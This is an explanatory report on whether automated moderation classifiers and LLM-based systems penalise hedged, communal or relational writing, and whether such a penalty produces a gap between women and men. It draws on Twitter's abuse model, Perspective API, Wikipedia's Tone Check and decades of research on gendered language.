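# Gender Bias in Automated Content Moderation: Do Classifiers Penalise Hedged and Communal Persuasion?

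## What the claim is and how classifiers moderate posts

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules on what people may post. On large platforms, programs called moderation classifiers do much of the first sorting. A classifier scores each new post for how likely it is to break a rule, and if the score is high enough, the platform removes the post, labels it, limits its reach or sends it to a human reviewer. Some critics argue that women more often persuade through softened claims, shared identity and personal relationships, and that classifiers penalise this style.

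Take a post about a library, written twice.

> The council must keep the Mill Road library open. Closing it will cut 400 children off from free books. Email your councillor before Thursday and ask for a no vote.

> I think we should try to keep the Mill Road library open. Closing it would probably cut 400 of our children off from free books. Perhaps we could all email our councillors together before Thursday and ask them to vote no?

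Both versions ask the same people to do the same thing by the same day, so they form a matched pair: two texts with the same content that differ only in style. (A strict reader may object that "would probably" is a weaker claim than "will". Writing pairs that escape this objection is harder than it looks.)

The second version is full of hedges, words or phrases that soften a claim. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) sorts hedges into four kinds: lexical hedges such as "I think" and "perhaps", modal qualifiers such as "might", approximators such as "sort of", and uncertainty markers such as "it seems like". The second version also uses communal language, which stresses warmth, cooperation and the group ("we", "our", "together"). Its opposite, agentic language, stresses drive, achievement and control. For example, the writer could say that she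 leads the campaign and will deliver 2,000 signatures.

Relational persuasion is broader than hedging. It means persuading through shared experience, care or personal connection instead of direct assertion, as in "my two learned to read in that building, and I know many of yours did". A sentence like this adds a fact as well as a tone, so relational persuasion is harder than hedging to test in matched pairs. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same vocabulary and counts a text as persuasive if it aims to influence the reader, whether or not it succeeds. The study showed that 13 large language models (LLMs) write more communal messages to women and more agentic ones to men. Because it measured how models address women, it provides no evidence about how women themselves write.

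A classifier would very probably take no action on either of the two library posts, because neither breaks any ordinary rule and both should score close to zero. A difference in style can only matter for posts that already score near the cutoff for moderation.

### From a post to a decision

Twitter staff described one production system in unusual detail in *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022). The system was a model for detecting "marginal abuse", meaning tweets that are nasty without clearly breaking the rules. Five people reviewed each sampled tweet against a list of content types, including dehumanisation, sexual harassment and insults to someone's intelligence, and the majority verdict became the tweet's label. Engineers then trained the model on 514,658 labelled tweets, 47,193 of them abusive.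 Training adjusted the model's roughly 100 million internal numbers to make its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

The model gave each new tweet a score between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning a higher probability of abuse. Twitter chose a threshold, the score above which a system acts on a post. Tweets above the threshold stayed on the site, but Twitter did not recommend them to people who did not follow the author. Twitter also used the scores to help rank replies and to decide when to prompt users to reconsider before posting.

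The style penalty is the difference in score or decision between the two texts of a matched pair. Suppose a platform reduces the reach of posts that score above a threshold of 0.70. If the direct library post scores 0.03 and the hedged one 0.06, the score doubles but both versions keep their reach. If an angrier post about the same vote scores 0.68 in its direct version and 0.73 in its hedged one, the gap is only slightly larger, but only the hedged version loses reach.

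A classifier of the Twitter kind is never given the written rule, so it has to infer the standard the labellers applied from their examples. An LLM can be given the rule directly. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes a written policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a platform can change its rule by editing the text, without retraining. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. Many systems therefore combine the two. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes small, fast models handling most posts and LLMs handling grey areas such as sarcasm or complex harassment.

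The shift to LLMs is well under way. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would roll out more advanced AI for enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals by users whose accounts it has disabled. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that LLMs have already replaced half of the company's requests for human review. Much of the evidence for the claim about style comes from LLMs doing other jobs, so it bears more closely on moderation now than it did when platforms relied on models like Twitter's.

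### Counting the mistakes

Every post falls into one of four categories, depending on the classifier's decision and the correct decision. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 posts, 500 of which break a rule.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post breaks the rule | 400 true positives | 100 false negatives | 500 |
| Post is acceptable | 190 false positives | 9,310 true negatives | 9,500 |

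The false positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system wrongly flags, here 190 out of 9,500, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it misses, here 100 out of 500, or 20%. The true positive rate is the share of rule-breaking posts that it flags (80%), and the true negative rate is the share of acceptable posts that it doesn't flag (98%). With a fixed model, lowering the threshold to catch more of the 500 rule-breaking posts also means wrongly flagging more of the 9,500 acceptable ones.

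The false positive rate is often confused with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, that share is 190 out of 590, or 32%, while the same classifier's false positive rate is 2%. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, written for the digital rights group EFF, York and McSherry (2026) report from leaked documents that Meta's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This number is more likely the share of deletions that were mistaken. Taken literally, it would be a false positive rate, but a platform that deleted three quarters of all peaceful Arabic posts would barely function.

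Real systems often miss harmful posts and often flag acceptable ones. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an outside audit of the live moderation tool on the streaming site Twitch, found that the tool missed 78% of hateful content at its strictest setting. Models with similar overall accuracy can also make opposite errors. In tests on Arabic posts, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found that an LLM tended to flag neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while smaller trained classifiers tended to miss subtler kinds of sexism. The false positive rate matters most for the claim about hedged persuasion, because the claim is that acceptable posts are penalised for their style.

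All of these counts assume a known correct answer, which in practice is what the labellers decided. If the labellers marked hedged posts down, a model that copies them will look accurate, and the counts will not show the penalty as error.

### Three things called gender bias

Some studies of gender bias in moderation examine posts about women, regardless of who wrote them. Park, Shin and Fung (2018), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, found that a classifier trained on an existing dataset labelled "You are a good woman" as sexist, probably because of the word "woman". They measured the problem with 576 pairs of template sentences that were identical except for the gender term. Error rates for male and female terms differed widely in models trained on about 18,000 tweets labelled for sexism, but were nearly the same in models trained on a larger and more balanced set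 of 60,000. Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024), in *Watching the Watchers*, audited four leading cloud moderation services and concluded that bias concerning women had been "mostly rectified", though bias concerning LGBTQ+ people and people of colour remained.

The treatment of posts *by* women is a separate question, and researchers have measured it less because hate speech datasets rarely record the author's gender. The group gap is the difference in outcomes between posts by women and posts by men. Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022), in *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, estimated authors' gender with a second classifier. In one of their datasets, human annotators had labelled 25% of feminine tweets and 12% of masculine tweets offensive, but 4% of feminine tweets and 6% of masculine tweets hateful. The direction of the gap therefore depends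 on the label. Because these figures are shares of all tweets, they don't show whether annotators judged one group more harshly or that group's tweets were in fact more offensive or hateful.

Another problem with their method is that the second classifier inferred gender from the wording of the tweets, so it would count a man who writes in a style typical of women as a woman. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, avoided this by estimating gender from profile photos. The photo method also makes errors (it agreed with human raters about 94% of the time), but they do not come from the text being tested.

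Outcomes can differ between men and women without unfair treatment, and the difference can disadvantage men. In *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), 7.6% of men and 2.1% of women reported that TikTok had removed something of theirs that others might find offensive. The men had posted more such material, which appeared to account for the whole difference. Outside moderation, *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) found that emotion-recognition software made more errors on men's posts than on women's in almost every comparison.

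The claim about hedged and communal persuasion belongs to neither of these groups, because it concerns a style that women are thought to use more than men. A classifier could penalise that style in a post written by a man that never mentions women. The claim becomes one about women only if the penalty on the style produces a group gap.

### The claim as a chain

Getting from style to a group gap takes three links.

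1. Style: women write hedged, communal or relational posts more often than men do.
2. Scoring: the model gives that style a worse score when the content is equal.
3. Consequence: the worse score changes what happens to the post.

Any of these links can fail while the others hold. The style link fails if the women and men who post on a given platform write alike, even if studies of conversation or office email have found differences. The consequence link fails if the scores differ but stay on the same side of the threshold, or if a human reviewer reverses the decision before it takes effect.

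The scoring link has the most direct experimental support, though not from moderation. Kharchenko and colleagues had seven LLMs grade simulated job interviews, using hedged and confident versions of each answer with equivalent content. Hedged answers averaged 2.61 on a five-point scale and confident ones 3.28. (Their abstract reports a 25.6% penalty, which is the gap divided by the lower score; dividing by the higher score gives about 20%.) In *It's How You Ask*, a study of writing assistance, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4, now an old model, rewrite 427 real requests in a style associated with women and in one associated with men. The requests in the women's style drew plainer and less formal responses. Adding a man's or a woman's name as the sign-off changed almost nothing. So a model can respond to style even when it shows no response to an explicit sign of gender, and a test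 that only swaps names would miss the effect.

It is doubtful that this carries over to moderation. An interviewer wants confidence, and an LLM grading on the interviewer's behalf may well treat "I think" as a weakness. Rules against abuse don't reward confidence. If anything, softening a sentence should make it look less abusive, which would favour the hedged library post. A penalty is more plausible under rules about spam, manipulation or poor quality, where a personal appeal to "all of us" might resemble something the rule targets. This is an untested guess, and the answer could differ between rules.

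Even if all three links hold, the effect shrinks along the way. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 2% of acceptable direct posts and 4% of acceptable hedged ones, a style penalty of two percentage points. Suppose also that 30% of women's acceptable posts and 25% of men's are hedged, and that nothing else differs. The false positive rate is then 2.6% for women (0.70 × 2 + 0.30 × 4) and 2.5% for men. In general

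group gap = (women's share of hedged posts − men's share) × style penalty

which here gives 0.05 × 2, or a tenth of a percentage point. An error rate that doubles for the style has almost disappeared in the comparison between women and men. It has not disappeared for a woman who hedges in nearly everything she writes, who bears close to the full two points, as does a man who writes the same way. Someone who finds no group gap has therefore not shown that there is no style penalty, and someone who finds a style penalty has not shown that women as a group do noticeably worse.

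No published study seems to follow all three links through a production moderation system. Repeated searches of preprints in early December 2026 found none, but did not cover journals outside computer science. The closest is the Twitter audit, which had a live model, real tweets, human labels and a known consequence. Yee and colleagues looked for words that were unusually common among false positives, and found identity terms, reclaimed slurs and political vocabulary. But they did not record who wrote the tweets, and they first removed common words using a standard stopword list. That list includes "we", "our", "together" and "perhaps", so they would have missed a penalty on these words, which make a post hedged or communal.

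## Choosing which moderation decision to examine

The Twitter audit examined only whether a tweet was abusive enough to lose recommendations. A large platform makes several decisions about the same post, often with a separate model for each, and a hedge that helps the post with one model may hurt it with another.

> Fenn's is the best bakery in Leeds. Go on Saturday and get the rye.

> I think Fenn's might be the best bakery in Leeds. My sister took me there, and I'd love us all to go on Saturday and get the rye.

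A toxicity model should score both near zero. A filter for promotional language would probably give the first a higher score, because "the best bakery in Leeds" is a boast, while "I think" makes it an opinion in the second. A model that detects hidden advertising might flag the second, since paid influencers often write like friends. A ranking model that favours confident posts would show the first to more people.

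Anyone investigating a system therefore has to find out which decision changed what happened to the post, and then what the labellers for that decision were looking for.

### Toxicity removal

Much research on toxicity relies on Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. By that definition, a hedge should lower the score or leave it unchanged.

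Hedges aimed at the reader are a likely exception. "Perhaps you could try reading the report" contains two hedges and is rude. Arguments in comment sections may include many sentences like it, so a model trained on them may have learned to associate "perhaps you could" with hostility. A test should therefore include both this kind of hedge and hedges that qualify a claim.

No one seems to have published such a test, although researchers have used the service heavily. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 241 papers, 18 of them critiques. Of the rest, 83 treated Perspective as a baseline to evaluate and 140 used it to measure online discussion, evaluate language models or filter their training data. If its scores contain a style penalty, that penalty has probably affected those results to some extent.

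Communal language carries more risk than hedging here, because groups sometimes mark belonging with words that outsiders use as insults. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose LLMs (including GPT-4o and Llama 3, both now old), with Perspective as a baseline, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs, including the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. No system's output reliably matched the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Toxicity models can therefore misclassify solidarity as abuse, at least when it is expressed with a slur, but the result doesn't extend to words like "we" and "together".

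### Filtering promotional language

Rules against promotion target praise that a reader cannot check. A hedge weakens the praise, so it should lower the classifier's promotion score. Communal wording could raise the score, because advertisers also write "join our family" and "together we can". There seems to be no published test of either prediction on a social network's promotion filter.

The best documented system of this general kind is Tone Check, built by the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia. Wikipedia's page on it, *Edit check/Tone Check*, describes a language model that detects "promotional, derogatory, or otherwise subjective language" in text before it is published. The model is a version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is far smaller than current LLMs. When it flags a passage, the editor sees a prompt and can revise the passage or dismiss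 the prompt and publish anyway. The harm from a wrong flag is therefore an interruption and perhaps some discouragement. The Foundation has also planned a silent mode, which would tag the edit without showing the editor the prompt.

The Foundation built the tool mainly for newcomers. Its analysis of English Wikipedia in October 2024 found that 56% of newer volunteers' additions contained peacock words, Wikipedia's name for empty praise such as "legendary". Other editors reverted 22% of those additions, compared with about 15% of additions without such words.

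#### What the labels reward

The training labels came from Wikipedia's volunteers. Developers found about 2,000 positive examples through the template that volunteers use to mark peacock language, and negative examples made up the other half of the data (Wikimedia Foundation, *Retrain peacock detection model for production use*, 2025). A model trained this way should learn to flag inflated praise, and hedging makes praise less inflated.

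Wikipedia also discourages weasel words, vague phrases such as "some people say" that suggest a claim without supporting it. English Wikipedia treats these separately from peacock language, but other editions may not. In the Wikimedia Foundation's *Verify cost of gathering peacock training/evaluation data for top 20 languages*, a Norwegian editor said the Norwegian edition has no peacock guideline apart from its general page on weasel words, and a Romanian editor said volunteers there use the two labels more or less interchangeably. The developers then suggested searching for weasel-word reverts to find more data. Data gathered this way would include some hedges labelled as faults, so the same product could favour a hedge in one language and penalise it in another.

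The Wikimedia Foundation did broaden the evaluation data by collecting reverted edits whose summaries cited the neutral point of view policy, which covers much more than praise (*FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*).

Encyclopaedia articles do not use "I" or "we", so a flag on "I think Fenn's might be the best bakery" would be correct under Wikipedia's rules even if "I think" triggered it. The same flag would be an error on a social network. A style penalty in Tone Check would therefore be weak evidence about other platforms unless the test used hedges that an encyclopaedia allows, such as "probably" or "about".

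#### Accuracy, threshold and languages

The Foundation's researchers first trained four models, which were weak. On test data that was half positive, their accuracy ranged from 53% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate model found 45% of the positive examples and, as its other scores imply, wrongly flagged about 22% of the negative ones. These figures don't describe the live model, which developers retrained. The developers also warned that real edits would include far fewer positives than the test data, which makes false alarms a larger share of all flags.

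A high threshold limits the damage, and the Wikimedia Foundation's *ToneCheck.js*, which runs in the editor's browser, sets the default at 0.8. The code also ignores quoted text. It sends the model the new passage, the article's title and the language, but nothing about the editor. Gender can therefore affect the model's output only through the wording or the title, and a biography's title usually reveals the subject's gender, not the writer's.

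In one of the developers' sample requests, the model scored "this is a great example of work" at 0.882, which is high enough to trigger a prompt. Adding "I think" would make the sentence less promotional but more openly subjective, so the score could rise or fall. An outsider could easily check this, because the Foundation offers the model through a web interface.

The model's first version covered English, French, Japanese, Spanish and Portuguese. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *AI/ML Request*, it now supports 17 languages, including Arabic, German, Russian and Chinese, and the Foundation wants about 1,000 labelled samples for each further language. Scores may not mean the same thing in every language. Where labelled data is scarce, the Foundation's *Score probability evaluation for languages without enough data* recommends comparing the language's score distribution with the English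 one and adapting the threshold if their centres differ by more than 0.05. Without that adjustment, a passage could pass in one language and be flagged in another for reasons unrelated to its style.

#### The trial

In September 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation began a randomised trial of Tone Check on French, Japanese and Portuguese Wikipedia. Its *Report on Tone Check leading indicators* covers the first two weeks, when the prompt appeared in 125 of 1,377 published additions (9%) in the test group. Editors finished 66.7% of the edits in which they saw the prompt, compared with 68.3% of similar edits in the control group, so few people seem to have given up because of it. In 57% of the published edits with a prompt, the editor dismissed at least one prompt.

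When writers revised their text in response, other editors reverted the result about half as often as comparable control edits. This probably overstates the tool's effect, since people who revise when asked may be more careful to begin with. Across all new additions, the revert rate did not change significantly.

The Wikimedia Foundation then planned to switch Tone Check on by default for newcomers on the three trial wikis in late March 2026. On its task list, that step is complete and the extension to all wikis is still open. A related feature, Revise Tone, uses the model to point newcomers to passages already in articles. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Revise Tone Structured Task* reports that in a 2026 trial on four wikis, task completion was 38.7% higher than for ordinary copyediting, with no drop in edit quality. Any style penalty from Revise Tone would fall on whoever wrote the passage.

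There appears to be no published check for gender differences. The early results compare devices, levels of experience and wikis. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Run an A/B test to evaluate impact of Tone Check* sets out safeguards, such as pausing expansion if completion falls by 20% or more, but none of them covers gender. The Foundation also listed adversarial testing, which in practice meant making the prompt's uncertainty clearer and discussing problem cases with volunteers.

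The trial's measure of false positives could hide a style penalty. It counts only people who decline to revise and say the prompt was irrelevant, so it misses anyone who gives in to a mistaken prompt and rewrites a good sentence. If people who hedge are also more likely to give in, which is only a guess, the measure would understate the errors made against them.

### Detecting undisclosed advertising

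Advertising rules in many countries require people to disclose that a company has paid them to recommend a product. A hidden advertisement differs from an honest tip in the payment, which the text doesn't show. Developers training a classifier to detect hidden advertisements therefore need a substitute for the correct label. They might take posts tagged "#ad" and delete the tag before training, or ask reviewers to guess. In both cases the model learns what paid posts tend to sound like, which can include the friendly tone that brands often pay influencers to use.

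Suppose that 10,000 posts recommend products, 200 of them are hidden advertisements, and 60% of the hidden advertisements use a friend-to-friend style, compared with 20% of the honest posts. That makes 120 advertisements and 1,960 honest posts in this style, so about 5.8% of the posts written this way are advertisements, compared with about 1% of the rest. An accurate model would use the style because it is a real clue. Yet 94% of the posts in that style are honest, and even with better labels, their writers would face a higher false positive rate than honest people who write plainly.

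Hedges probably have the opposite effect, because advertisements rarely include doubts such as "I'm not sure it's worth the price." The second bakery post combines a hedge with a personal connection. If a test used only posts like it, the two effects could cancel out and the score might not change, so the two features need to be tested in separate pairs.

A platform can also look at discount codes, affiliate links and repeated mentions of one brand, so wording may matter less than it seems. A model that relies on these signals would treat both bakery posts alike. There seems to be no published test of how detectors of hidden advertising treat hedged or relational recommendations, so the predicted penalty on friendly recommendations is plausible but unsupported.

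### Quality scoring and ranking

A ranking model orders acceptable posts by score, so a small difference in score can put one post below another. Ranking has no threshold below which a post is unaffected by its score.

Whether a ranking system reduces the reach of hedged posts depends on the target its designers choose. If they train the model to predict clicks and replies, hedged posts lose reach only if readers respond to them less. If they use an LLM to judge quality, a penalty is more likely, because LLMs marked down hedged answers in simulated job interviews. LinkedIn users who changed the gender on their profiles to see whether their reach would grow were testing a ranking system, not a removal rule.

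Other targets are likely to favour communal and relational writing. Jigsaw added experimental classifiers to Perspective that score "bridging" attributes, which are thought to help people talk across divisions. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) ranked comments by seven of these attributes: nuance, compassion, personal story, reasoning, curiosity, affinity and respect.

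The definitions favour relational persuasion more clearly than hedging. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) counts a comment as a personal story if it shares an experience of the commenter or of someone the commenter knows. "My sister took me there" would qualify. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), which describes a dataset built around similar attributes, defines compassion as identifying with other people's feelings or showing concern or support for them. Its definition of respect includes deference to views that the commenter doesn't share, so "I think" might count towards respect. But a commenter who hedges her own claim without mentioning anyone else's view would not obviously meet that definition.

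Between three and ten crowdworkers judged whether each training comment contained the attribute, and the label was the share who said yes. A personal-story score of 0.6 therefore means that roughly six raters in ten would see a story, not that the story is good or persuasive. There is some evidence that ranking by such scores changes how a discussion feels. In one experiment, reordering news comments by constructiveness and curiosity raised readers' ratings of respect, trustworthiness and interest. That experiment supports only those two attributes, not personal story.

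Length also complicates the comparison, because hedging adds words. The direct library post has 30 words and the hedged one has 41. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* found that, for questions about protests, the comments picked by the bridging scores were much longer and more substantial than those picked by engagement or by approval across different groups. A higher score for the hedged post might therefore reflect its length rather than its style.

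Researchers have little time left to separate the two on Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which no one will be able to repeat a test on it. Jigsaw stopped considering new requests for access after February and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. The newer moderation systems that Chance and Chang examined score harms such as hate and harassment, so they don't replace the classifiers that rewarded compassion or personal stories. A platform could ask an LLM to score those qualities, but that would be a different model and would need its own test.

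In the table below, the two middle columns are predictions based on what each model scores, not findings.

| Decision | Predicted effect of hedges | Predicted effect of communal or relational wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity removal | Helps or makes no difference, except in sarcasm | Usually helps; hurts if it includes reclaimed slurs | Chance and Chang found errors on reclaimed slurs; no known test of hedges |
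| Promotion filter on a social network | Helps | Unclear; may resemble marketing | No known test |
| Tone Check on Wikipedia | Unclear; softens praise but may sound subjective | Hurts if written in the first person, as Wikipedia's rules intend | Live trial, with no published results for hedges or gender |
| Detection of undisclosed advertising | Helps slightly | Hurts friend-to-friend recommendations | No known test |
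| Ranking that favours confidence | Hurts | Unclear | Indirect: LLMs marked down hedged interview answers |
| Ranking by bridging attributes | Helps slightly or makes no difference | Helps, especially personal stories and compassion | Definitions only; no known test with matched pairs |

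## Checking whether women and men write persuasion differently

A penalty on hedges or friendly recommendations disadvantages women as a group only if women on the platform use them more often than men do. Linguists and psychologists have studied this question for fifty years, mostly by recording conversations. Much less of their evidence concerns writing, and very little concerns posts meant to persuade.

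### Lakoff, Tannen and their critics

The modern debate began with the linguist Robin Lakoff's *Language and Woman's Place* (1973), which described a "women's language" rich in hedges, tag questions ("it's a lovely library, isn't it?"), intensifiers such as "so" and "really", and adjectives such as "lovely". Lakoff attributed this style to social position, with men dominant and able to be assertive while women learned to be tentative and polite. According to Svendsen's *Lakoff and Women's Language* (2019), Lakoff saw the style as both displaying and reinforcing women's inferior position. Lakoff acknowledged that she had little data and asked other researchers to test the idea.

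Deborah Tannen, also a linguist, put more weight on what people want from a conversation. Her bestseller *You Just Don't Understand* (1990) contrasts rapport-talk, which builds connection, with report-talk, which conveys information and secures standing. She associated rapport-talk with women and report-talk with men. Relational persuasion is close to rapport-talk. Someone who recommends a bakery by saying "my sister took me there", for example, is drawing on a relationship. In a later article for managers, Tannen (1995) warned against assuming that other people feel what we would feel if we spoke as they do. A labeller who writes "I think" only when unsure could misread every "I think" in the training data as a sign of doubt.

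Critics objected that the style follows status more than gender. William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins proposed in 1980 to rename it "powerless language", because men in weak positions use it too. Lakoff also attributed the style to status, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The distinction still matters when choosing a sample, because comparing women who joined a platform last month with men who run companies may show a gap that is due more to status than to gender.

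Hedges also serve several purposes. A writer may be unsure when she writes "I think they close at four", but she is probably just being polite when she writes "I think you may have the wrong bakery". "It's the best rye in Leeds, isn't it?" invites a reply. The sociolinguist Janet Holmes argued that women do not necessarily hedge more than men, but that women's hedges are more often for the sake of the relationship and men's more often for precision. If she is right, a simple count of hedges could show no difference between women and men even though they use them quite differently.

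### The size of the difference in speech

The meta-analysis *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?* (Leaper and Robnett, 2011) combined 29 studies with 3,502 participants. In every study, the participants were adults talking face to face. Women used more tentative language than men, with an average effect of d = 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.32).

The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation). It can be converted into a more intuitive figure, the chance that a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the difference between two such people's scores, measured in standard deviations, has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the area under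 the standard bell curve to the left of a value. For d = 0.23, this is Φ(0.163), or about 56%, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

Leaper and Robnett also calculated the effect for each kind of tentative language. The last column below converts their figures with the same formula.

| Feature | Example | d | Chance that a random woman uses more than a random man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | "I guess", "kind of" | 0.15 | 54% |
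| Tag questions | "isn't it?" | 0.23 | 56% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | "I'm not sure if this is right" | 0.33 | 59% |
| Intensifiers | "so hard" | 0.38 | 61% |

The differences between these rows are not statistically significant. Leaper and Robnett's category of hedges is also narrower than the usual one because it excludes disclaimers such as "I'm not sure", which also soften a claim. For the broader category, the effect in their data is probably between 0.15 and 0.33.

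The overall figure is sensitive to extreme samples. When Leaper and Robnett removed the most extreme tenth, d fell to 0.15, and when they removed a fifth, it fell to 0.12. The setting mattered more. In laboratories d was about 0.28, and elsewhere it was 0.09, where the confidence interval just includes zero. Students showed a larger gap (0.31) than other adults (0.10), but every student sample came from a laboratory, so it is unclear which of the two made the difference. The gap was also larger in conversations of more than ten minutes (0.37) than in shorter ones (0.19). Publication year made no significant difference between 1977 and 2008, so there is no sign that the gap was closing.

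If women hedge because men outrank them, the gender gap in hedging should widen when women talk to men. Leaper and Robnett found that the gap did not differ significantly between mixed and single-sex conversations, though only five samples, totalling 209 people, were single-sex. They concluded that tentative language reflects sensitivity to others more than a lack of assertiveness. Their result for group size fits that conclusion poorly. Before the analysis, they had reasoned that a larger gap in groups than in pairs would point to assertiveness and competition. The gap was larger in groups (0.43 against 0.18), although the difference narrowly missed significance.

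If a heavy hedger is someone who hedges more than three quarters of men do, 25% of men qualify. Under the bell-curve assumption, 30% of women qualify if d is 0.15, and 28% if it is 0.09. The invented shares of 30% and 25% in the earlier calculation of the group gap were therefore roughly realistic for hedges in speech.

### Interviews, emails and other writing

Hiring research often relies on a corpus of job interviews that Olof Arnell analysed in a 2020 thesis at Mälardalen University in Sweden. Kharchenko and colleagues cite the thesis's main result, that women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.32. At those rates, women used one more hedge than men about every 560 words, or about every fourteen posts the length of the hedged library post. Without the spread between individuals, we can't calculate how much women's and men's hedging rates overlap.

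Women used 10.95 lexical hedging verbs, such as "think" and "believe", per 1,000 words, 57% more than men (6.96). Men used slightly more hedging adverbs and modal verbs, such as "probably" and "might". Across all hedges, women used 1.78 more per 1,000 words than men, a little under half the gap for lexical verbs (3.99). A model that reacted only to "I think" would therefore affect women more than the totals suggest, while one that reacted only to "probably" might affect men more.

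Another student thesis, *Gendered verbal behaviour in gatekeeping encounters*, compared men and women in forty job interviews on turn length, hedges, boosters (words that strengthen a claim), fillers and pauses, and found no significant difference in most of them. Forty interviews are too few to rule out a gap as small as Arnell's, and the thesis suggests that a female interviewer or the speakers' youth may have reduced the difference.

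Emails are closer to posts. Communication researcher Nicholas Palomares asked nearly 300 students to write some. UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?* reports that he found no gender difference on neutral topics, such as recommending a good restaurant. People became more tentative when a topic made them think about gender and did not fit their own. Women might therefore hedge more about cars and men more about make-up, depending partly on whom they are writing to. Palomares concluded that the differences between men and women are small and change often.

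This result is the most relevant to a platform, because recommending a restaurant is a small act of persuasion. It also means that a man or a woman could equally have written either of the two bakery posts.

Findings from academic writing are mixed. *Gender Differences in Hedge Word Use in Psychology Dissertation Abstracts* (Zwahr-Castro, Huerta and Kamal, 2020) reported that women used more hedge words than men. But *Gendered use of hedges in the discussion and conclusion sections* (Alhuqbani and Alhuqbani, 2025) describes the evidence for gender differences in academic prose as limited, despite many studies. Academic training teaches everyone to hedge, which may reduce any difference between women and men.

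Evidence for communal language is even thinner. An earlier meta-analysis by Campbell Leaper and Melanie Ayres found that women used slightly more affiliative speech (d = 0.12), which supports or connects with others, and men used slightly more assertive speech (d = 0.09). Van Koevering and Field cite research in which women favour "we" and men favour "I". Counting "I think" separately from other uses of "I" would keep hedges from hiding part of this pattern.

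### Self-promotion and the effect of hedged appeals

Researchers have found larger gaps when people describe their own abilities. Exley and Kessler (2022), in *The Gender Gap in Self-Promotion*, gave online workers twenty maths and science questions and then asked how far they agreed, from 0 to 100, that they had performed well. The workers knew that an employer might see the answer and use it to set their pay. Women rated themselves 13 points lower than men with the same score. Telling everyone their exact score and rank reduced the gap to 7 points. The gap was just as large when no employer would see the answer, so men were not simply exaggerating for money. There was no gap on a verbal test.

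Exley and Kessler used number scales because free text is hard to score for positivity. Their experiment therefore shows a difference in self-assessment, which may or may not appear in participants' wording.

LinkedIn profiles give some evidence from a real platform. WIA Report's *The Gender Gap in Self-Reported Leadership Skills on LinkedIn* (2025) describes research in which women were 16% less likely than men to list leadership skills, after allowing for occupation and company. The gap nearly vanished at the companies rated best for work-life balance. *Are There Gender Differences in Professional Self-Promotion?* (Altenburger, De and colleagues, 2017) compared similarly qualified MBA graduates and found women less likely to fill in free-text fields such as the summary. At most universities, women were as likely as men to complete structured fields such as honours and skills. A sample of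 summaries would therefore leave out a larger share of women than men.

Citations show a similar pattern over a much longer period. *Men Set Their Own Cites High* (King, Bergstrom and colleagues, 2016) found that men cited their own papers 56% more than women did in 1.5 million papers published from 1779 to 2011. This may be partly because men had more earlier papers to cite.

All of this concerns agentic language about oneself. A woman who undersells her maths score may still write a blunt post about a library, and no one seems to have measured whether people who undersell themselves also write less bluntly about other subjects.

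Whether hedged appeals persuade less is a separate question, and it matters for ranking models because they may learn from readers' reactions. The best-known experiments are by the psychologist Linda Carli. In *Gender, Language, and Influence* (Carli, 1990), pairs of people discussed a topic on which they disagreed. Women spoke more tentatively than men only when paired with a man, which fits the status account better than Leaper and Robnett's pooled result does. Tentative women influenced men more than assertive women did, but influenced women less. Men's style made no difference to their influence. Carli then tested the effect of style directly by playing recordings of identical arguments to 120 listeners. In remarks reported by The Independent, she later said that men considered the assertive women more competent but less likeable.

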